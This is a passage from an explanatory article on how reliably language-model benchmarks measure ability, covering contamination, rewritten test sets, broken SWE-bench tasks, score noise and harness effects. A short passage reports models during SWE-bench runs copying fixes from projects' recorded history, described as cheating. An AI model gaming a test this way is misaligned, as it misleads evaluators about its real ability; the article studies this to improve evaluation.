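| Chat models, MMLU | 6.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Chat models, GSM8K | 15.4 points | 2.7 points |

The gap between the older and newer models almost disappeared. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, as expected if the newer ones had already been trained on similar tasks.

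Newer models' lead over older ones also depended on the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests, but they are usually scored without showing the model a list of options, by checking which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had almost no lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options with letters, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU without the lettered options cut their lead there to 0.8 points. Memorized questions are an unlikely explanation for a lead that depends so much on format, so most of the lead on MMLU seems to come from skill at lettered multiple choice rather than greater knowledge.

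### When the adjustment hides a real advantage

Training every model on the same task data before testing makes the comparison fair for someone who plans to fine-tune the model anyway. For example, a hospital that will train a model on its own records has little reason to care which candidate was previously trained on more exam-style questions.

A buyer who plans to fine-tune a model needs to know how well it will perform after that training, rather than out of the box. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) call this "model potential" in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Two benchmarks ranked a random pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before this training and about 88% afterward (an average Kendall's τ of 0.52 and 0.76). A ranking made on one benchmark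 after such training is therefore a more reliable guide for choosing a model to fine-tune for another task.

The adjustment is much less fair to a finished chat model. Suppose one company spends months teaching its model to reason through word problems and a rival doesn't. The first company's users get a model that is better at word problems, but fine-tuning both models on 600,000 math problems teaches the rival's model the same skill. Post-training largely teaches such skills, so using the adjustment to compare two post-training methods could erase the difference the evaluator wants to measure.

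A reasonable test is to change the question format and see whether the model keeps its advantage. A lead that appears only with lettered multiple-choice options will benefit few users. If the model also leads when people ask the same questions in their own words, then practice on test-like questions taught it something useful, and that gain should be included in its score.

Comparing models at equal training computation can also hide an advantage. Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which used a similar amount of training computation. By the study's measure this is no progress, but the newer model is about a ninth of the size and needs much less computation to run.

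The practice given equally to all models also has to resemble the test. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have ten options, newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4 after equal practice, perhaps because most practice questions had four options. On a version of MMLU-Pro cut to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. A gap that remains after equal practice may therefore reflect either ability or unsuitable practice material.

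Outsiders can apply the method freely only to models with downloadable weights, which excludes most of the leading ones. It also does not fully remove the effect of a leak. In the contamination experiments described in the previous section, more than half of the score inflation remained after later training on clean problems.

### What a drop on new questions means

Evaluators can check for memorized answers by writing new questions and seeing whether the score falls. If a model gets 85% on a public test and 73% on a new version, the 12-point drop could arise because memorized answers no longer help, because the new questions are harder, or both.

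To separate them, the evaluator needs solvers who can't have memorized the old questions, such as people who have never seen them or a model whose training ended before the test came out. If these solvers fall from 80% to 71%, greater difficulty probably accounts for about 9 of the 12 points:

$$(85-73)-(80-71)=3$$

The baseline works best when the solvers' score on the old questions is close to the model's. Solvers who get 1% of the old questions right can drop by at most one percentage point on the new ones, and solvers who get 99% right may score almost as well even if the new questions are harder.

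### GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K

The best-known new version is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues built at the data company Scale AI and described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from language models. The researchers matched them to GSM8K's problems by the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers.

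The largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. Scores dropped for nearly all the Phi and Mistral models and, to a lesser extent, for the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored about the same on both tests. The table pairs four models whose scores dropped with models that had similar scores on GSM8K.

| Model that dropped | GSM8K | GSM1k | Model with a similar GSM8K score | GSM8K | GSM1k |
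|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 42.8% | 41.9% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |

Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways that GSM1k wasn't harder than GSM8K. First, they showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked them to find the odd one out. People were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Third, two models that predate GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both.

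The human results are good evidence that the two tests are similarly difficult, though 14 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. The old models are nearly useless as a baseline. GPT-2 XL, for example, solved only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k. The pairs in the table are more convincing, because harder questions should have lowered the scores of both models in each pair.

A drop in one model's score is weaker evidence than a pattern across a whole model family, because the size of the drop can depend on the prompt. With a different prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while an early Gemini 1.5 Pro's grew from 0.5 to 3.5.

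A drop also doesn't prove that test questions leaked. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which suggests some memorization. But Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the text a relatively low probability, and the Llemma models hardly dropped even though their published training data contained a few GSM8K questions. Developers can also overfit to a test without a leak if they collect very similar training problems or release whichever model version scores best on the test.

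A steady score also doesn't prove that nothing leaked. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, but the company is unlikely to have excluded GSM8K only from its largest model's training data. More likely, Mistral Large could solve such problems anyway, so it gained little from training on them.

GSM1k can't serve as an unseen test indefinitely. The researchers promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest, so newer models may have trained on it.

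### MATH-Perturb and small edits to old problems

Editing an existing problem takes less work than writing a new one, and the wording stays close enough to the original that a model may wrongly reuse a solution it has memorized. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and had 12 doctoral students write two versions of each. The simple version has a different answer but can be solved with the same method, while the hard version looks almost the same as the original but needs a different method.

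In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give presentations, and the chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The hard version gives the presenters an order and asks for the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit in the middle, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts, and in about three of its ten failures it treated the new condition as the old one.

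| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The simple versions are the better check for memorized answers, and comparing training problems with test problems provides a control. Of the 279 problems, 164 are from MATH's official training set, which developers may legitimately use, and 115 are from its test set. MetaMath's score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems and rose from 24.4% to 26.1% on the test problems. If the edits had made the problems harder, scores should have fallen on both sets. These two models had probably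 memorized some training problems, and there is no sign that they had memorized the test problems.

The drops on the hard versions are larger but are much weaker evidence of leaks, because Huang and colleagues designed those problems to need more advanced skills. They report no human scores to measure how much harder the problems are. o1-mini's score fell by 14.6 points on problems from the MATH training set and 17.4 on those from the test set. If memory of MATH were the main cause, the drop should be larger on the training problems, unless the test problems had leaked just as widely.

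The researchers also read 20 errors from each of two models, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. They mostly mean memorized methods, for example when a model applies a familiar technique without checking that it still fits. Users will run into this fault too, so the hard versions are useful for measuring it even if they can't detect a leak.

### Questions renewed by date

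LiveBench, a general test, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, keep adding new questions and record their dates. An evaluator can therefore limit a test to questions that appeared after the model's training data ended. This protects against leaks better than editing old problems does, as long as the developer honestly reports a cutoff date that includes post-training. New questions can still resemble old ones, since contest writers reuse ideas.

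The difficulty of the questions can change from one batch to the next, so one model's score in March can't be compared with another's in September. The evaluator has to run both models on the same batch. An older model whose training ended before either batch appeared can also serve as the clean baseline. If it scores 5 points lower on the September questions, those questions are probably harder than the March ones.

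Renewing a benchmark's questions doesn't correct for some models having practiced more for that kind of test. GPQA and MuSR aren't renewed tests, but the organizers of a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face thought both were unlikely to have leaked, because access to GPQA was restricted and MuSR was new. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer base models still scored about 1.5 points higher than older ones on each test at equal training computation. After the models had equal practice, the gap was 0.2 points or less.

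### Private test sets and the companies that keep them

Another option is to keep the questions secret. Developers can't train on a test they have never seen, but everyone else then has to trust whoever holds it. Bansal and Maini (2025) point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that Scale AI ran leaderboards with private questions that ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere, both of which it listed as customers. A company that sells training data and also grades the results has a reason to write tests that favor its customers. It may also favor them unintentionally by using the same people for both jobs.

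To test how using the same annotators for training and evaluation could affect results, the researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet act as the annotators of two rival companies. Each model answered the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged both copies on 805 other prompts. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 49.3% of the time, while Claude preferred it 60.9%.

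This is the two-teacher experiment suggested in the section on language-model judges, and the 11.6-point difference is good evidence that such judges favor models trained on their own answers. It is weaker evidence about human annotators, who differ from one another more than repeated runs of one model do. The experiment also tested preferences, and a judge's taste has less influence when answers are graded against a key. Bansal and Maini saw no such favoritism in Scale's actual rankings. On GSM1k, which Scale kept private at the time, Cohere's Command model dropped 6.5 points, one of the largest declines.

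They recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and separate the people who grade models from those who supply training data. These are sensible minimum standards, but secret tests have other problems. Testing a model through its company's servers sends the questions to that company, so the GSM1k team held back some extra problems in case the others leaked. Outsiders also can't check a secret test for mistakes, and the recent history of coding benchmarks suggests there may be many.

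### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from public Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and its fix must pass hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers select the tasks from a larger set to remove faulty ones, and the benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned.

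The second reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out memorized details. Each model reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given a task's identification number, produced the description and the exact fix, with line numbers.

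The two problems make each other worse. A model that has seen the repaired code may know to use the name "get_annotation", but a model that fixes the bug on its own will probably fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning relied on its memory of a later version of the software.

This is strong evidence that models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered or how much its score rose as a result. If all 31 of those successes came from memory, they would account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. The inflation could be smaller, since some successes may have been good guesses, or larger, since memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's published evidence therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion that progress on the test no longer reflects meaningful improvement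 in real programming. But the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and inflation of several points is enough to make a gain of that size hard to interpret.

Not all other evaluators have abandoned the test. The research group Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark but still runs 484 of the 500 tasks.

### The replacement fails too

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning turned up fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too, because of broken tasks rather than leaks. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a human reviewer judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken. An independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a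 post on the forum LessWrong, found that 15–24% were unsolvable.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is suspiciously high for a benchmark with so many faults. In the agents' review, 4.1% of tasks had tests that were too lenient, and another 23% or so had faults that could make a correct fix fail, such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions. A model that solved every task except that 23% would score about 77%, so the top model must have passed some of them through luck, knowledge of the project's conventions, memory or cheating.

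In mid-June, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because models had copied fixes from the projects' recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Lambert mentions an open model that did this in 24% of its attempts at SWE-bench tasks. Because the models find these fixes during the test, cleaning the training data would not prevent the copying.

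After Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Each model ran in its own company's coding tool. The two tests differ in many ways, so the change doesn't measure how much either model gained by cheating. A cleaner comparison would run both models on the same tasks twice, once with each project's later history available and once with it removed. If removing the history lowers one model's score much more than the other's, copied fixes probably explain part of that model's original result.

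## How large must a score difference be before it means anything?

Even on a test with no leaked or faulty questions, two models can get different scores when neither is better. One may have had a lucky run, the questions may happen to suit it, or its developer may have run the test under more favorable conditions.

How large a score difference must be to mean anything depends on the test. A 1-point gap on MMLU is larger than the noise from rerunning it, while a 4-point gap on the science test GPQA may not be. Differences in how developers run a test can change a score by tens of points, and more data won't remove them.

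### Running the same test twice

Chat models choose each token partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. To measure this variation, *Olmo 3* ran its tests three times on each of 14 models and averaged the models' standard deviations. The last two columns below, calculated from those averages, show the score gap that two equally good models would exceed only 5% of the time.

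| Test | Standard deviation of one run | Gap with one run per model | Gap with nine runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 points | 4.1 points | 1.4 points |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 0.88 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Averaging *k* runs divides the noise by the square root of *k*, so nine runs reduce it to a third. The same developers averaged 32 runs of the 2024 AIME contest, and that average had a standard deviation of 0.54 points, so a single run must have a standard deviation of about 3 points.

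When the developers continued the reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-parameter model, its GPQA score fell from 58.1 to 56.7, which could easily be noise given these figures. Its IFEval score rose from 89.0 to 93.8 and its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Rerun noise is unlikely to explain either of these larger changes.

The true noise may be slightly higher, since standard deviations from three runs tend to be too low. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 2.0 points over five runs of Qwen3-1.7B on GPQA Diamond, a smaller subset of GPQA.

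Small tests are much noisier. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three math tests and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent answers to AIME's 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points. One extra correct answer on AIME adds 3.3 points. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

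Some evaluators set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the model always gives its most likely answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless people will use the model that way. A temperature of zero can change the average score and hide noise without removing it. For example, if a model has a 55% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly, repeated sampling shows that it is nearly guessing, but at temperature zero it gets full credit every time.

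### How many questions are enough?

A test contains only some of the questions that its writers could have asked. Miller treats them as a random sample from a much larger pool, which gives each score a margin of error like that of an opinion poll. For a share *p* of *n* independent questions, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \qquad\qquad p \pm 1.96\times\mathrm{SE}$$

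If a new model wins 55% of comparisons on 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 59%. The new model is probably better, but its advantage could be tiny or substantial. With 100 prompts the interval would be 45% to 65%, and with 2,000 it would be 53% to 57%. These intervals include the noise from answering each prompt only once, but not any bias in the judge.

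The formula understates the standard error when questions are related. The reading test DROP asks many questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error on DROP tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that is right, a reported margin of ±4 points should be ±7 to ±10.

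### Why the same questions give a sharper comparison

If model A scores 60% on 500 questions and model B scores 55% on a different 500, the 5-point lead has a margin of ±6.1 points, so chance could explain it. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the margin, because neither can gain from an easier set. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, then reveal nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements matter:

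$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Here *a* is the share of questions that only A answers correctly and *b* the share that only B does.

| Questions | Only A correct | Only B correct | Margin on A's 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different 500 for each model | – | – | ±6.1 points |
| The same 500, and the models rarely disagree | 10% | 5% | ±3.4 points |
| The same 500, and the models often disagree | 25% | 20% | ±5.9 points |

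In the second row, A's lead is very unlikely to be luck. Results for two versions of one model usually resemble that row, so this method helps developers most when they compare their own checkpoints. A direct win rate already has this advantage because both models answer every prompt.

Pairing works better when combined with repeated runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, a gap must be 11 points to be convincing without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many answers per problem. Wang found that when models answer the same questions, the randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Rerunning an existing test can therefore be more useful than writing a longer one.

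Published scores rarely come with question-by-question results. Wang's shortcut is to use the standard error of one model's score, which on many tests is about the same as the standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions. By this estimate, two models near 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified must differ by about 3.5 points for the gap to be convincing.

A developer can also work out beforehand whether a test is large enough. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a true 3-point improvement four times out of five takes about 970 questions, even with pairing and no randomness in the answers. In another, a test with 198 questions can reliably detect only differences of at least 13 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten answers.

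### Prompts, limits and software

This arithmetic does not correct for running two models under different conditions. Prompt format is the simplest example. A model may do badly because the prompt's layout differs from the one it learned in training. In *Lecture 12* of his post-training course, Lambert cites a survey by Schulhoff and colleagues for the warning that a mismatch can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

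A grading program must find the final answer in the model's text. *Olmo 3* describes an experiment in which a model was trained on data with special tokens marking the turns of a chat. The model began to produce those tokens in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to 0%. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the grading program's failure to read the answers. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.0%.

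The token budget, which limits how long a model can reason, affects scores most on hard tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model must discover by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort in the benchmark's standard set-up.

Agents usually have a time limit too. Lambert reports that allowing three to five times as long on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line tasks, raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points. A slow server could therefore make the same model score lower.

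The software that runs a model and returns its output can also contain errors. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of the open model Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular program for this. vLLM correctly handled only 218 of the model's more than 1,200 attempts to use a tool. Three incompatibilities between vLLM and the template that formats Kimi's conversations caused the failures. Lambert puts the success rate after they were fixed at 99.9%, without any change to the model.

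Even the hardware may affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME, though some of that was probably noise because the test has only 30 questions.

### How a harness took one model from 0% to 97%

Claude Opus 4.6's jump from 0% to 97.1%, mentioned in the first section, comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report. The organizers hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. Opus made the jump in a variant of one game, with a harness built at Duke. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without that harness. The organizers concluded that such harnesses mostly measure the human effort put into them, and decided to leave them out of the official ranking.

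But running a model "without a harness" still requires someone to decide what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) pointed out that the official set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI already used these general settings in its products, so the gain didn't come from coaching the model on the games.

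GPT-6 Astra later showed an even larger effect. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% with a harness that preserved its reasoning. With that harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level. Astra mainly needed access to its earlier reasoning to play well, although the standard results alone would have suggested that it needed a large token budget.

The choice of harness also affects scores on practical work. On *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% with a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% with a specialized agent. The difference between the last two scores was larger than the gap between Opus and the smaller Sonnet model in Claude Code.

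### Why two laboratories' scores rarely match up

Each company tunes its prompts and software to its own models and seldom publishes all the details. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but only GPT-5.6 Sol had the new settings. The two scores also seem to come from different games. The 30.2% is described as four times the previous record, which fits GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the official ranking but not its 13.3% on the easier public games. So the comparison doesn't show which model is better.

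Academic papers have the same problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed how the developers of 21 open models had tested them on AIME. Some averaged scores over 64 answers per question while others used one answer, and the length limit ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. When the researchers retested several models under the same conditions, the reported gains from reinforcement learning on one small DeepSeek model were within that model's run-to-run variation. There may still be small real gains that AIME has too few questions to detect.

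Testing models under identical conditions isn't always fair either. The *Olmo 3* team gave every model the same limit of 32,768 tokens and acknowledged that some would probably do better with more. Using each developer's preferred set-up shows what its customers can get, but the models are then no longer compared under one set of rules. ARC Prize now publishes results from both shared and developer-preferred set-ups, and labels them. François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, accepts different settings if companies clearly report them and the cost.

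Developers should report the exact model and harness, the prompt, the sampling settings, the token and time limits, the serving software and the number of runs. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives part of this information, listing the temperature and token limit beside each score, and provides a tool for checking whether other companies run the model correctly. Developers should also publish question-by-question results so that outsiders can make paired comparisons without paying to rerun the test. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adds that they should say which tests guided their decisions and which they kept aside. Disclosure lets others repeat the tests under matching conditions, though it won't make mismatched scores comparable.

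### When a model has to be right every time

An average can also hide how consistently a model succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

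The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. The stricter score is the chance that four answers to each of the four variants, 16 in all, are correct. On that measure the same five models averaged 86%. If *c* of a model's six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

One mistake in six attempts lowers this to 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions, so one unreliable question can lower it sharply.

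If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six attempts. The other half came from questions it sometimes got right, and asking again can reveal only these failures.

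The stricter consistency score also separates the models more. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single answers and by 29.4 points on consistency. But the margins of error are wider too. Astra led GPT-6.2 Sol by 5.5 points on consistency, with a margin of about ±6.7 if the two scores are treated as independent, so it isn't clear which model is more reliable.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86% measures performance on known weak spots rather than in ordinary use. People working alone got 91% of the original questions right, so the best models were already more accurate than a typical person on a single try. The score also depends on what counts as a failure. Counting refusals, cut-off answers and software errors as correct would raise Claude Fable 5.2's score from 73.7% to 76.9%.

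### Checking a claimed improvement

- **Number of questions.** On 500 questions, two models near 70% need to differ by almost 6 points if nobody has compared their answers question by question.
- **Number of runs.** With one run per model, a 4-point gap on GPQA can be rerun noise. On a contest with 30 questions, look for an average of at least ten runs.
- **Matching conditions.** Check the prompt, reasoning effort, limits and harness. If a company copied its rival's score from the rival's own announcement, a lead of a few points is weak evidence.
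- **Number of tests tried.** Among 20 independent tests of two equally good models, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference.
- **Cost of a mistake.** For work that runs unattended, ask how often the model succeeds on every attempt, since a high average may not be enough.
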